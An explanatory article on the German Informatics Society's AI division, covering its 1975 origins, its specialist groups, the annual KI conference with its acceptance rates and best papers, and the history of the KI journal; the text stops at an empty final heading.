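# The AI Division of the German Informatics Society, Its Conference and Its Journal

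## How the division began and how it is organised

The Fachbereich Künstliche Intelligenz (FBKI) is the artificial intelligence division of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German Informatics Society. It holds the annual German Conference on Artificial Intelligence, or KI conference (KI is the German abbreviation for AI), and publishes a journal, *KI – Künstliche Intelligenz*, with Springer. The division grew out of a group of about thirty scientists who met in Bonn in February 1975, when most West German professors of computer science wanted nothing to do with the subject.

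The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) was founded in 1969 and is based in Bonn. It is a non-profit association that promotes informatics in research, teaching and practice. In an introduction for students, online in August 2026, GI reported 17,000 members, 230 corporate members, 14 divisions and more than 150 specialist groups. A division covers a broad field such as software engineering or databases, and a specialist group (German: Fachgruppe) covers one subfield. English-language pages call the AI division (FBKI) a section, a chapter or a department.

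### From a meeting in Bonn to a division of GI

AI research in West Germany started in the late 1960s among a few young assistants. Rudolf Seising and Frank Dittmann describe this in their introduction to Bibel and Furbach's *Formierung eines Forschungsgebiets* (2018), a history of the AI group at the Technical University of Munich that the Deutsches Museum published. Wolfgang Bibel, who worked in Munich on automated theorem proving (programs that find mathematical proofs), remembered a 1969 gathering at the Chiemsee, a Bavarian lake, as perhaps the first of its kind, and said that nothing happened for a long time afterwards.

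An unofficial meeting on cognitive methods and systems took place in Hamburg in April 1973. Seising and Dittmann date the official history from 18 February 1975, when about 30 scientists came to the University of Bonn at the invitation of Gerd Veenker, a professor there who also worked on theorem proving. The circle, now 51 people, met again on 7 October at the University of Dortmund, just before GI's annual meeting. GI's first specialist group for AI grew out of this circle.

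The group was a four-person subcommittee of an eight-member committee for the "digital processing of continuous signals". Hans-Hellmut Nagel, a professor in Hamburg, chaired the committee. In 1978 the committee took the name "Cognitive Systems" and had two subcommittees, one for pattern recognition and one for AI. The AI group had a newsletter from May 1975, which was the forerunner of the KI journal, and in March 1977 it held a workshop near Bad Honnef that later grew into the conference series.

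Established professors were mostly cool or hostile to AI. In 1975 Bibel applied for his Habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, with a thesis on theorem proving. On 4 May 1977 the qualified members of the Munich mathematics department voted, with no one against, to end the procedure. Friedrich L. Bauer, a pioneer of German computer science, had written in his review that an applied science must seek the most efficient solution, or at least one more efficient than those already known. Bauer thought that Bibel's plan to automate much of programming broke this rule, and that the thesis relied on persuasion where it needed proof. Bibel's superior, Klaus Samelson, cited the Lighthill report of 1973, a British review that found the results of AI disappointing, as a general argument against Bibel's interests. Jörg Siekmann, who led a theorem-proving group in Karlsruhe, later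 compared the quarrel to the Cold War.

Much of this account comes from interviews with AI researchers that the sociologist Petra Ahrweiler conducted for a 1995 study, so it is largely one side's memory, though Bauer's surviving review supports the Munich part. The dispute was also more about theorem proving than about AI as a whole. Researchers working on language and on images had the support of their institute heads, and the three groups at first knew little or nothing of one another. Ahrweiler saw the conflict as a scientific revolution in Thomas Kuhn's sense, in which a new framework replaces an old one. Seising and Dittmann, in Bibel and Furbach, reject that reading because AI became part of the existing informatics rather than replacing it. They call GI's AI subcommittee the decisive actor in that process.

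Those separate circles are why the division later included such different groups. Seising (2023), in *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, traces West German AI to five lines of work: theorem proving, language processing, image processing, expert systems (programs that apply specialists' knowledge) and cognitive science. Many of the people involved had not trained as computer scientists. Nagel was a physicist who had worked at the particle laboratories CERN and DESY, and Veenker was a mathematician. One of the early language projects belonged to the Institute for the German Language. By April 1984 GI's AI group had a working group on cognition, which ran a workshop on human-machine interfaces jointly with a Munich discussion circle. The subcommittee of four has since become a full division with its own specialist groups.

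### Its place inside GI

The division is legally part of GI. Under the bylaws that GI's members approved (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2020), GI's council (German: Präsidium) decides whether to set up or dissolve a division, while each division decides on its own specialist groups. The council meets at least twice a year and sets guidelines, membership fees and the budget. Between meetings, a smaller board runs GI. It consists of the president, three vice-presidents and one or two council delegates. A division needs the board's approval to charge its members an extra fee.

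The divisions also influence the council, because their speakers sit on it. The English translation of the bylaws gives these seats to the speakers of "special interest groups", which is probably a mistake. Gesellschaft für Informatik's *GI-Präsidiumssitzung am 29./30. Januar 2026 in Bensberg* (2026) records that the council cast 27 votes on its delegates to the board, far too few if the speakers of the society's more than 150 specialist groups all had seats. At the same meeting, the council confirmed a division's speaker and deputy. The FBKI is therefore represented on the council but has no automatic seat on the board.

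A division of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) may write a paper of its own, but only the council can adopt a text as a GI recommendation. According to GI's *Prozess zur Verabschiedung von GI-Empfehlungen*, divisions or specialist groups usually draft these recommendations. They appoint an editorial team, discuss the text for up to two years, consult the other parts of GI that it concerns, and then ask the council to adopt it.

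Some GI groups that work on AI or related topics are outside FBKI, although FBKI describes itself as the host of all activities within GI that relate to AI or its subfields. According to the Gesellschaft für Informatik's membership form of March 2024, *Antrag auf Mitgliedschaft in Fachgruppen der GI* (2024), the group on neural networks belongs to the division for the foundations of informatics, the group on user-centred AI to the division for human-computer interaction, and the group on informatics and ethics to the division for informatics and society. The form also lists two FBKI groups as shared with other divisions: user modelling with human-computer interaction, and knowledge management with business informatics.

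### Leadership and membership

Members elect the division's managing body for three years, and the body may also include appointed experts. A speaker and a deputy lead it. FBKI's *Ralf Möller and Alexander Steen new speakers of the Section* (2024) announced the present pair, who took office in January 2024. Möller was then director of the Institute for Information Systems at the University of Lübeck. Steen is a junior professor in Greifswald and the main developer of the theorem prover Leo-III, so he works in the field that Bibel and Veenker had to defend. GI's council confirmed both in February 2024, as the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Präsidiumssitzung am 1. und 2. Februar 2024 in Siegburg* (2024) records. A three-year term would take them to the end of 2026.

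The division also holds a general meeting of its members at the KI conference. The 2023 meeting took place on 28 September at that year's conference in Berlin, with online participation, according to FBKI's *Recent news*.

People who want to join the division must first become GI members and then add the division in GI's online member area, as FBKI explains. Members receive the KI journal. On the March 2024 form, the division's fee was 30 euros a year, or 10 euros at the reduced rate, and students and trainees paid nothing. This fee covers all of the division's specialist groups. Members also pay a separate fee to GI. The Gesellschaft für Informatik's *GI-Präsidiumssitzung am 25./26. Juni 2026 in Siegburg* (2026) reports that the council set this fee at 129 euros for 2027, with a reduced rate of 25 euros. GI's bylaws also allow people to join a single group as associate members without becoming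 full GI members. Associate members pay a higher supplement and can vote only in that group. Since January 2026, GI has expressly required group leaders and their deputies to be full members.

In January 2024 GI's president, Christine Regitz, said that the division had almost 1,000 members and called it the largest network of AI researchers and practitioners in the German-speaking world. To attract more young members, the division offered free membership to 500 students, school pupils and trainees in 2019, and it renewed the offer several times.

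### The specialist groups

Specialist groups do the division's work in the subfields. The table compares the April 2024 and August 2026 versions of FBKI's *Special Interest Groups* page.

| Specialist group | Subject | April 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity and User Modeling (ABIS) | Software that adapts to the person using it | yes | yes |
| Agentic Systems and Social Mechanisms (ASSM) | Software agents and their interaction with the people they act for | no | yes |
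| Cognition | Models of human thinking | yes | yes |
| Computational Intelligence (CI) | Neural networks, fuzzy logic and evolutionary methods | yes | no |
| Declarative Programming (DeklProg) | Languages in which the programmer describes the problem instead of the steps | yes | yes |
| Deductive Systems (DedSys) | Automated theorem proving | yes | yes |
| Distributed AI (VKI) | Several intelligent systems working on one problem | yes | no |
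| Knowledge Discovery, Data Mining and Machine Learning (KDML) | Finding patterns in data and learning from them | yes | yes |
| Knowledge Management (WM/KI) | Collecting and sharing knowledge in organisations | yes | yes |
| Knowledge Representation and Reasoning (WR) | Storing facts in a form from which a program can draw conclusions | yes | yes |
| Planning and Configuration (PuK) | Working out sequences of actions and combinations of parts | yes | yes |

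The number of groups has fallen from ten to nine. Computational Intelligence and Distributed AI have left the list, and Agentic Systems and Social Mechanisms has joined it. Distributed AI dated from 1992 and, by its own account in FBKI's *SIG Distributed AI (VKI)*, was one of the first professional groups on the topic. It dealt with autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, and from 2002 to 2017 it helped to organise MATES, a German conference on the subject. The new group's title covers many of the same topics, as does a workshop on agentic systems and social mechanisms at the 2026 conference, for which Özcep (2026), in *CfP*, invited papers. Whether the new group formally succeeds Distributed AI is only a guess, because the old group's page, still online in September 2025, names no successor, and the workshop call mentions neither group.

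In April 2024 the division's list also included groups and task forces that had become inactive, among them those for spoken language, image understanding, language generation and robot systems. Language and image processing were two of the founding research areas of West German AI, but neither has its own active group in the division today. Theorem proving, the area that met the most resistance in the 1970s, still has one.

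Besides its specialist groups, the division has task forces, which are smaller working groups on a single theme. In August 2026 there were three: one for the Interdisciplinary College, a spring school; one for explainability, transparency and safety (ExTraSafe); and one for AI in education (KIS).

The education task force, for example, mainly produces texts for schools and teachers. FBKI's *Recent news* lists a 2025 publication by Losch and six co-authors, *Was alle über Künstliche Intelligenz wissen sollen* ("What everyone should know about artificial intelligence"), and an article on the AI skills that pupils need. Many of the task force's members, including Ulrich Furbach, co-author of the Munich history, also edited or wrote chapters of a Springer textbook on AI for teachers.

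Germany's federal states set school curricula, so neither the task force nor the division can add any of this to them. Their members have other ways to reach the education ministries. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg, who co-wrote the 2025 publication and chaired the KI conference in 2020, has sat since 2023 on a Bavarian education ministry advisory board for schools that specialise in informatics, according to the university. She serves as an individual expert, so the division is not responsible for any effect her advice has on Bavarian schools.

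### Partners, and the work that other bodies do

The division represents German AI as a whole abroad. EurAI's *German Artificial Intelligence Society (GI-FBKI)* lists it as a member of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, the umbrella body of the national AI societies. Bibel founded the association's forerunner, the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence, in 1982 and was its first president.

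The link with CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, is looser. The German chapter of CLAIRE (2021) held its first meeting on 28 September 2021 at that year's KI conference, and GI's managing director, Daniel Krupka, gave one of the welcoming speeches. But CLAIRE's German office is at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Saarbrücken.

Outsiders most easily confuse the division with DFKI, and the two share people. Möller headed a DFKI department when he became speaker. His predecessors Matthias Klusch and Ingo Timm also held DFKI posts, Timm alongside a chair in Trier. Writing for DFKI in *Professor Wahlster als einer der 10 prägenden Köpfe der deutschen KI-Forschung ausgezeichnet*, Karger (2019) reported that five of the ten people GI named in 2019 as formative figures of German AI history had worked at the centre at some point.

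The division and DFKI have little in common in kind or scale. DFKI is a public-private company with sites in nine cities, and its robotics centre in Bremen alone has 100 to 120 researchers, according to Straube (2026). Karger (2022), in *DFKI Supervisory Board elects new chairman and new vice chairwoman*, reported an estimated financial volume of 82.8 million euros for the company in 2022. The division has almost 1,000 members. At 30 euros each, their fees would bring in less than 30,000 euros a year, even if no one paid the reduced rate, and the fee includes the journal.

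The division runs no laboratories and does not employ its member researchers. Universities do both, as do DFKI and the other centres in the network of six German AI competence centres that Seising and Piel (2024) describe in *IGGI*. Research money comes mainly from the federal research ministry, the German Research Foundation and industry. When GI itself enters into a contract or applies for a grant, its management signs for the whole society.

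Work on the field's own history was divided in the same way. #KI50, which produced the list of ten formative figures, was a GI project within the federal research ministry's Science Year 2019. The project also had an 18-member jury draw up ten questions for the future of AI, which the Gesellschaft für Informatik announced that November in *KI-Fachleute benennen 10 Zukunftsfragen der KI-Entwicklung im Wissenschaftsjahr 2019* (2019). A separate project at the Deutsches Museum, IGGI, did the archival research, with funding from the ministry from 2019 to 2023. Seising and Piel report that its staff recorded more than 40 interviews with people from the early years. GI opened its archive to them and organised a conference with them in Berlin in May 2022 on AI in Germany between 1975 and 2000.

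## How the annual conference works and what it publishes

The KI conference usually takes place in September and lasts three to five days. It moves between university towns, occasionally including one in Austria. The division's board is also the conference's steering committee.

### From working-group meetings to the 49th conference

The division counts its conferences from the Dortmund meeting of 7 October 1975. Alexander Steen, Johannes Fähndrich and others compiled the German Informatics Society's record of the series, *German Annual Conference on Artificial Intelligence (KI)*. It begins with four one-day meetings of GI's AI group, in Dortmund (1975), Stuttgart (1976), Nuremberg (1977) and Bad Honnef (1979). The fifth conference, in Bad Honnef in January 1981, was the first with a broad programme. Jörg Siekmann, a theorem-proving researcher from Karlsruhe, chaired its programme committee.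 The series was called the German Workshop on Artificial Intelligence (GWAI) from then until 1992, and has been called KI since 1993.

The 2026 conference was the 49th. The count covers the 52 years from 1975 to 2026, minus 1978, 1980 and 2000, when there was no conference. It excludes the March 1977 workshop near Bad Honnef.

Springer has published the proceedings since 1981, and since 1994 they have appeared in its international series *Lecture Notes in Computer Science* (LNCS). In several years, including 2019, 2021 and 2023, the conference took place together with INFORMATIK, GI's annual meeting.

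### From the call for papers to the proceedings

KI 2026's *Call for Papers* lists two ways to submit new research to the conference. Full papers could have up to 12 pages, excluding references, and had to make a substantial technical contribution. Technical communications could have up to 6 pages and could present work in progress, a software demonstration, a new benchmark problem or a position. All papers had to be in English.

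Authors submitted papers by 12 April, after the organisers had extended the deadline by ten days, and received decisions on 22 May. Review was single-anonymised, so reviewers knew who the authors were, but authors did not know who reviewed them. Reviewers judged papers on relevance, significance, originality, soundness and presentation. The committee could also accept a paper in the shorter form. Authors then had one week to prepare the final version, and at least one had to register and present the work. Springer published the accepted papers in LNAI, the AI subseries of LNCS. Wolter (2026), in *KI2026*, announced that the chairs would also invite outstanding papers to the KI journal, which has its own review.

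KI 2026 lists a programme committee of 96 members, 83 of them at institutions in Germany. Eleven of the 96 also had papers accepted that year. In a community of this size, reviewers who can see the authors' names will often know the authors.

The conference also accepted two kinds of submissions that had already been reviewed elsewhere. Researchers could submit a three-page extended abstract of a paper recently accepted at a leading conference or journal, which received a light review based mainly on where the paper had appeared. The "IJCAI Near Miss" track was for papers that the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's largest conferences, had rejected in its second round of review. Researchers attached the original reviews, their reply to them and a plan for revision. The KI committee based its decision on those reviews and added only a summary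 review of its own.

### How selective the conference is

The division publishes acceptance rates for most years but has calculated them in different ways. For 2020 it lists 22.9% for full papers, which is 16 of all 70 submissions. For 2025 it lists 29%, although the 15 full papers were only 20% of all 74 submissions.

For 2025, the division lists 15 full papers at 29%, 4 technical communications at 27% and 4 extended abstracts at 57%. These rates fit 52, 15 and 7 submissions, which add up to the full total of 74. The rates therefore compare each kind of paper only with submissions of that kind, which explains the gap. The rates listed for 2023 likewise fit 48, 22 and 8 submissions, the full total of 78.

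The table compares selected years by full papers as a share of all submissions. The figures up to 2025 come from the German Informatics Society's record, which has none for 2024. The 2026 figures come from the publisher's description of the proceedings, reproduced on the bookseller Kinokuniya's page *KI 2026*.

| Year | Submissions | Full papers | Short papers or posters | Listed rate | Full papers as share of all submissions |
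|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 113 | 29 | – | 25.7% | 26% |
| 2009 | 126 | 78 | 15 | 61% (overall) | 62% |
| 2016 | 44 | 8 | 12 | 18.2% | 18% |
| 2019 | 82 | 16 | 10 | 19.5% | 20% |
| 2020 | 70 | 16 | 12 | 22.9% | 23% |
| 2021 | 59 | 16 | 4 | 33.8% (overall) | 27% |
| 2022 | 47 | 12 | 5 | 26% | 26% |
| 2023 | 78 | 14 | 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 2025 | 74 | 15 | 4 | 29% | 20% |
| 2026 | 78 | 12 | 19 | – | 15% |

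Submissions have fallen well below their 2009 peak, though they have risen since 2022. The share of full papers has also fallen, but the last column understates a full paper's chance of acceptance because the total includes short papers and abstracts. In 2025 that chance was about 29%.

The counts of short papers are less certain. For 2025, the division lists 4 technical communications and 4 extended abstracts. The publisher lists 8 and 5, which match the list of titles from KI 2025. The division may have left out full-paper submissions that the committee accepted in the shorter form, though that would not explain the fifth abstract. By the publisher's counts, 31% of submissions became full or short papers in 2025, and 40% did in 2026.

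The 2026 numbers also differ between sources. KI 2026's *Full Papers and Technical Communications* lists 34 accepted titles, while the publisher counts 32 contributions, including one extended abstract. The conference programme had 18 posters on short papers and 14 talks on full papers, two more full papers than the publisher counts.

### The conferences in Potsdam and Bremen

The 2025 conference took place in Potsdam from 16 to 19 September, alongside GI's Informatik Festival. It had six workshops, one tutorial and a special session on the origins of AI in Germany. Rudolf Seising, the historian of the early West German groups, contributed an extended abstract on the same subject. Many papers dealt with explaining or testing image classifiers, and others with flood prediction, chess and the translation of official texts into simple German. Ute Schmid of Bamberg co-wrote four of the 23 full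 and short papers.

The 2026 conference ran from 11 to 14 August in Bremen, at the university and at DFKI's Bremen site. According to the University of Würzburg's *KI 2026* (2026), it was held earlier than usual because IJCAI met in the same city from 15 to 21 August, which allowed visitors to attend both.

According to KI 2026's *Program*, Randy Goebel gave the opening keynote, on recurring scientific challenges in AI. Lea Schönherr spoke about threats to generative AI systems and ways to reduce them, and Steven Schockaert spoke about geometric representations of knowledge for systems that combine neural networks with logical reasoning.

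The talks on full papers covered old and new parts of the field, including route planning, belief revision (how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with them) and scheduling work in a stockyard. Other topics were medical images, the detection of machine-written text and attacks on robots through manipulated training data. One short paper covered social mechanisms, the interaction of people and their software agents. Thomas Vitry and three co-authors won the Springer Best Paper Award for a method of finding bias in a model without labelled data. The prize for the best poster went to work on safeguards for voice assistants in cars.

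On Thursday afternoon the conference moved to the Bremen Chamber of Commerce. Michael Spranger of Sony AI gave a keynote on the role of AI at Sony, and companies from logistics, engineering and car manufacturing then presented how they use AI. The Mercedes-Benz plant in Bremen, for instance, showed its quality control systems. The poster session followed on a ship on the Weser.

KI 2026's *Workshops & Tutorials* lists twelve workshops and marks seven as cancelled, without reasons. The remaining five were on explainability, transparency and safety (ExTraSafe), AI for software engineering, knowledge management, cyber forensics and the annotation of real-world data. The cancelled ones were on public interest AI, AI in production, AI in the humanities and education, musical cognition, planning, automated deduction, and agentic AI systems and welfare. Özgür Özcep had invited papers for the last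 of these, which was in the field of the division's newest specialist group.

The cancellations matter because many of the specialist groups meet at the workshops. They also left the programme with less on AI and society, although some papers still covered ethics and fairness. Earlier conferences had invited prominent speakers on these questions. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, known for his work on keeping AI under human control, gave a keynote at the 2021 online conference and had already spoken in Dresden in 1996. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who works on arms control, gave a keynote in 2019.

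### A moral test in a theorem prover

Two recent best papers illustrate the work the conference selects. The first, from 2022, combines theorem proving, one of the division's oldest subjects, with ethics.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) translates Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law into a formal language and puts it into Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs. Under this moral rule, a person should act only on a principle, which Kant called a maxim, that they could at the same time will to become a law for everyone.

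Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when everyone follows a bad maxim. Singh adopted the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading, on which a maxim is wrong if it would no longer achieve its own goal once everyone acted on it. On another reading, a maxim is wrong if the act would become impossible, as promising would die out if everyone made false promises. Singh did not use that reading because it cannot rule out killing, which remains possible however many people kill.

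The formal version has these steps:

- A maxim is a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G.
- A person wills the maxim if that person does A in every possible world where C holds.
- The maxim is effective for that person if G holds exactly when the person wills the maxim.
- The maxim is not universalisable if it stops being effective when everyone wills it.
- Any well-formed maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited.

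Singh added the last step as a new axiom to a logic of obligation that Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues had built in Isabelle. The addition took about 100 lines of code. An automatic search for counterexamples confirmed that the old logic did not already contain the rule. A second search found a model in which all the axioms hold, so the new logic is consistent.

This work led to the condition that a maxim be well formed. Without that condition, the rule produced a contradiction for maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", where the circumstances already contain the act and the goal. Singh had not found this condition in the philosophical literature.

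In the proof about lying, Singh defined a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly saying something false and whose goal requires someone to believe it. Singh also assumed that if everyone tells a particular falsehood, no one will believe it. If everyone wills the maxim, no one believes the statement, so the goal fails and the maxim is no longer effective. Isabelle therefore proves that lying is prohibited. A joke may involve the same false statement, but its goal does not require belief, so Isabelle proves that joking is permissible.

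A harder case is the murderer who comes to the door and asks where the intended victim is. Critics of Kant object that the rule forbids lying even here. Korsgaard replied that the murderer is also a liar, because he is hiding his plan, so the relevant maxim is lying to a liar. This maxim is permissible in Singh's system. But Singh comments in the published proof that the assumptions about what people believe are too weak to produce a prohibition and are not used, so the proof reaches Korsgaard's conclusion without the main part of her argument.

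Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a formal system is faithful to Kantian ethics, such as whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit killing. The new system passed all eight. The logic without the added rule passed none, and a 1976 formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two. This comparison favours the new system because Singh chose the tests and used them while developing it.

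The paper shows that a program can reach a moral verdict on a described action by steps that people can inspect, and can list the facts it used. That is an advantage over a system that has only learned to imitate people's moral judgements. But a person has to describe the action first, and writing the description involves much of the moral judgement. In Singh's example, a liar called John Doe includes that name in the circumstances of the maxim, which then passes the test because only people called John Doe would act on it. Singh calls the translation of real situations into maxims an open problem and says that the system is not ready for use. The paper also did not connect the logic to an AI system that acts, so it does not show whether such a system would follow the verdicts.

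Later work has improved the logic but done less to solve this problem. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) replaced Singh's definition of effectiveness with an explicit statement that an act causes its goal. In Olson's version, a person who makes a false promise to get money wills both that such promises work and that they do not, and this contradiction makes the maxim impermissible. Olson's logic also separates strict duties, such as not making false promises, from looser ones, such as helping others sometimes.

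Olson's proof about promises depends on the strong assumption that people believe promises to repay only if no one ever breaks one. Olson concedes that promising survives occasional failures and that the logic cannot yet express words like "most". Like Singh, Olson takes the maxim as given, so the logic might allow a murder if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still needs human moral judgement.

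### Testing image models under realistic conditions

The best paper of 2025, *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), addresses the more practical question of how a company can tell whether a ready-made image model will still work under the company's own conditions, such as motion blur or poor light. It presents DeepBench, an open-source tool for this.

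The team compared CLIP, a contrastive vision-language model from OpenAI, with two others from Google, SigLIP and ALIGN. These models turn an image and each possible label into lists of numbers and pick the label whose numbers are most similar to the image's.

In DeepBench, the language model GPT-4o reads a written description of the place of use and picks suitable distortions from a fixed list, such as rain for driving or clouds for satellite images. The team repeated this ten times for each of six areas of use and kept the distortions chosen in most runs. GPT-4o's choices matched the team's short list of distortions it should always or never choose in each area.

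Labelled test images are often scarce, so the tool also has a measure that needs no labels. The label flip probability is the share of distorted versions of an image for which the model changes its answer:

FP(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ [f(c(x, θₖ)) ≠ f(x)]

Here x is the original image, f(x) is the model's answer, c(x, θₖ) is the image after distortion number k, and K is the number of distortions. The bracket is 1 if the answer changes and 0 otherwise. Where labels exist, the tool also compares each model's error rate on the distorted images with CLIP's and averages the ratio over the distortion types.

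The next table shows both measures relative to CLIP, which is 1.00 by definition. Lower is better.

| Area of use | ALIGN, errors | SigLIP, errors | ALIGN, label flips | SigLIP, label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Food photos | 1.92 | 2.21 | 2.03 | 1.84 |
| Manufacturing | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| Medical images | 2.64 | 3.42 | 1.73 | 2.47 |
| Faces | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
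| Satellite images | 1.75 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.81 |

Koddenbrock and colleagues conclude that CLIP is the most robust of the three models. It makes the fewest errors on distorted images in all six areas, but part of its lead comes from being better on clean images. On undistorted medical images, CLIP's accuracy was 97% and SigLIP's was 59%, but the two were almost equal when the team measured only the additional errors that distortion caused. In driving, the other two models' answers changed less often than CLIP's.

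The label flip measure worked well as a substitute for labelled data. Accuracy fell as flips rose, with correlations between −0.79 and −1.00 across the three models and six areas. The measure cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong, because such a model never changes its answer.

The team also compared seven versions of CLIP. A large version with an activation function called QuickGELU (a formula applied inside the network) made the fewest errors in four of the six areas. The paper is inconsistent about image resolution. The team writes in one passage that higher resolution lowers robustness everywhere, but in the results the higher-resolution version made 3% to 15% fewer errors than the standard one in every area.

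Some tasks were easier than they sound. In the medical test, the models only had to recognise the type of image, such as a dental X-ray or a breast ultrasound, not find a disease. In the manufacturing test, they named objects rather than looking for defects. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether these models are safe to use for diagnosis or inspection. The team also left out vision-language models that write text. The method is the useful part for practitioners, who can apply it to their own images. Mario Koddenbrock, the first author, joined the conference's programme committee in 2026.

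### How important the conference is

The division calls KI one of the most important European AI conferences. The 2026 call for papers called it "one of the major European AI conferences", and the host repeated the claim in DFKI's *Bremen hosts 49th German AI conference*.

The series is old, and its keynote speakers are often well known internationally, but its size does not support the claim. The British conference of the specialist group SGAI, also a national series, accepted 47 full and 20 short papers from 93 submissions in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence XLII* (Bramer and Stahl, 2025). KI accepted 15 full papers that year. The difference in size between KI and the top international conferences is far greater. MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, a website that collects such figures, lists 4,717 submissions for IJCAI in 2020, when KI received 70.

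KI accepts a smaller share of its submissions as full papers than the British conference does, but the organisers' own rules imply that it ranks below the leading conferences. They invite authors to present short versions of work that those conferences have accepted, and let them resubmit papers that IJCAI has rejected. KI is better described as a national conference with international guests, where researchers in Germany from different subfields meet and doctoral students can present unfinished work.

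CORE, which runs the ICORE ranking of computing conferences, requires new entries to have at least 10 full research papers a year. KI had 12 in 2026 by the publisher's count, and 8 in 2016.

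## How the journal works and what it publishes

*KI – Künstliche Intelligenz* appears four times a year. It publishes research papers, project reports, summaries of theses, interviews and opinion pieces. Most issues have a single theme. The journal grew out of a newsletter that the first West German AI researchers produced for one another.

### The newsletter, 1975 to 1987

The newsletter, the *KI-Rundbrief* ("AI circular"), began in May 1975. The second issue followed in August, according to a reference in Bibel and Furbach's *Formation of a Research Discipline Artificial Intelligence and Intellectics* (2020). University researchers compiled and published the newsletter themselves, according to *Vom Schmuddelkind zum Fachbereich* ("From grubby child to division"), a memoir of the division by two of its members, Bürckert and Furbach.

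The newsletter was free. *On the Development of AI in Germany* (Bibel, 2020) puts its circulation at about 400 after a few years and 1,150 in 1984, which is more than the division's membership in January 2024. Bibel credits the newsletter and the annual meetings with building the community and keeping its members in touch. This is an organiser's recollection, but it is plausible because the early research groups had known little of one another.

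The historians Dinah Pfau and Helen Piel, who belonged to Seising's project at the Deutsches Museum, have since written an article with colleagues about the newsletter's editors and community. Hemmendinger (2023), in *Annals of the History of Computing 45:3, July-Sept 2023*, announced the article as part of an issue on AI in Europe.

### When the journal began

The journal dates from about 1987, although the division's own page, Gesellschaft für Informatik's *KI Journal*, gives 1998 as the founding year. *Die GI-Fachgruppe "Künstliche Intelligenz und Gesellschaft"* (Bonsiepen, 1990) appeared in the fourth issue of volume 4. The computer science bibliography dblp, in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)*, lists volume 2 for 1988 and one volume for every year since, so volume 1 belongs to 1987. The Finnish library catalogue Finna also gives 1987 as the start of the print edition, and TU Dresden's research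 database, in its entry *Künstliche Intelligenz*, lists the newsletter's title as ending that year. The division's date may be a slip for 1988, the first year that dblp covers.

One source suggests that the first issue with a publisher appeared in 1986. Günter (2011) wrote in *Gasteditorial*, the guest editorial of the anniversary issue, that it had appeared 25 years earlier, and compared the state of AI with that of 1986. The anniversary issue completed volume 25, so the organisers were probably counting volumes.

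The journal is slightly older than the division in its present form. According to Bibel, AI shared a GI division with the foundations of informatics from 1983 until it received its own in 1989.

Springer took over the journal at the beginning of 2010, according to the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Archive* of past issues. Several other publishers had produced it before then. Bürckert and Furbach write that through all these changes a small group of AI researchers both edited the journal and did the editorial office's work. They considered this unusual for a scientific journal.

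Claus-Rainer Rollinger was editor-in-chief from mid-1992 to the end of 1998, according to the contents list in dblp (2011). Andreas Günter followed until 2009. Klaus-Dieter Althoff was in charge after the move to Springer, which he described in the anniversary issue in *KI-Zeitschrift seit 2010 bei Springer* (2011). The publisher's page, *KI*, still listed Daniel Sonntag of DFKI as editor-in-chief in September 2024. Lars Kunze had replaced him by mid-2025, and DFKI's list of publications names Kunze as editor in January 2026.

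### Editors, article types and review

Each type of article has its own editor. Springer's *Submission guidelines* of April 2024 list eight, four of them at universities outside Germany (Oxford, Copenhagen, Umeå and Miami). Kunze, then at Oxford, was responsible for system descriptions. The table gives the rules for each type.

| Type | Length in pages | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical contribution | typically up to 20 | Original research that a general AI audience can follow |
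| System description | 4 to 6 | A working system, with a link for downloading it |
| Project report | up to 6 | Results of a research project; lessons about running it are welcome |
| Dissertation or habilitation abstract | up to 4 | For doctoral theses: a defence within the past year and at least the grade "magna cum laude" |
| AI transfer | 4 to 8 | A product or industrial application in which AI remains the main subject |
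| Discussion | 4 to 8 | A reasoned personal opinion, which may be provocative |
| Interview | no limit given | An associate editor conducts it |
| News | up to 1 | Conference reports, calls and announcements |

Guest editors usually put together the themed issues. Peter Fettke and Chiara Di Francescomarino, for example, edited the two 2025 issues on business processes and wrote the literature survey that opens the first. Authors can submit work outside the themes at any time. Accepted articles appear online first and then usually in the next printed issue.

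According to Springer's *Aims and scope*, review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. At the conference, reviewers know who the authors are. At least two experts assess each technical contribution. Reviewers judge a discussion piece by how it relates to the state of the field, how well it is argued and whether it suits the readers. Published opinions are the author's own and do not commit the division or GI. Everything except news items has a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes an article easy to cite.

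### From German to English, and from free to partly open

The journal moved gradually from German to English. By 2011 English articles had become common, and Bürckert and Furbach welcomed them because researchers abroad could cite them. The anniversary issue that December was labeled "Special German Edition", which suggests that German was already the exception. A few German titles still appeared in 2012. The 2024 guidelines list English as the journal's language, and every title in the 2025 volume is in English.

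The change meant the journal could reach more readers abroad at a time when its guaranteed readership at home, the division's members, was shrinking. Bürckert and Furbach put the membership at about 2,500 in 2011, more than twice the figure for 2024. Members receive the journal and can also read the full texts in GI's digital library. Other readers can subscribe through Springer.

Some articles are free for everyone to read. According to Springer's *Publish Open Access in this Journal!*, corresponding authors at almost 1,000 German universities and research institutes can publish open access, and the national DEAL agreement covers the fee. Bibel's history of German AI in the 2020 volume is open to all under this agreement, but his article with Furbach in the same volume requires a subscription.

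### What the metrics measure
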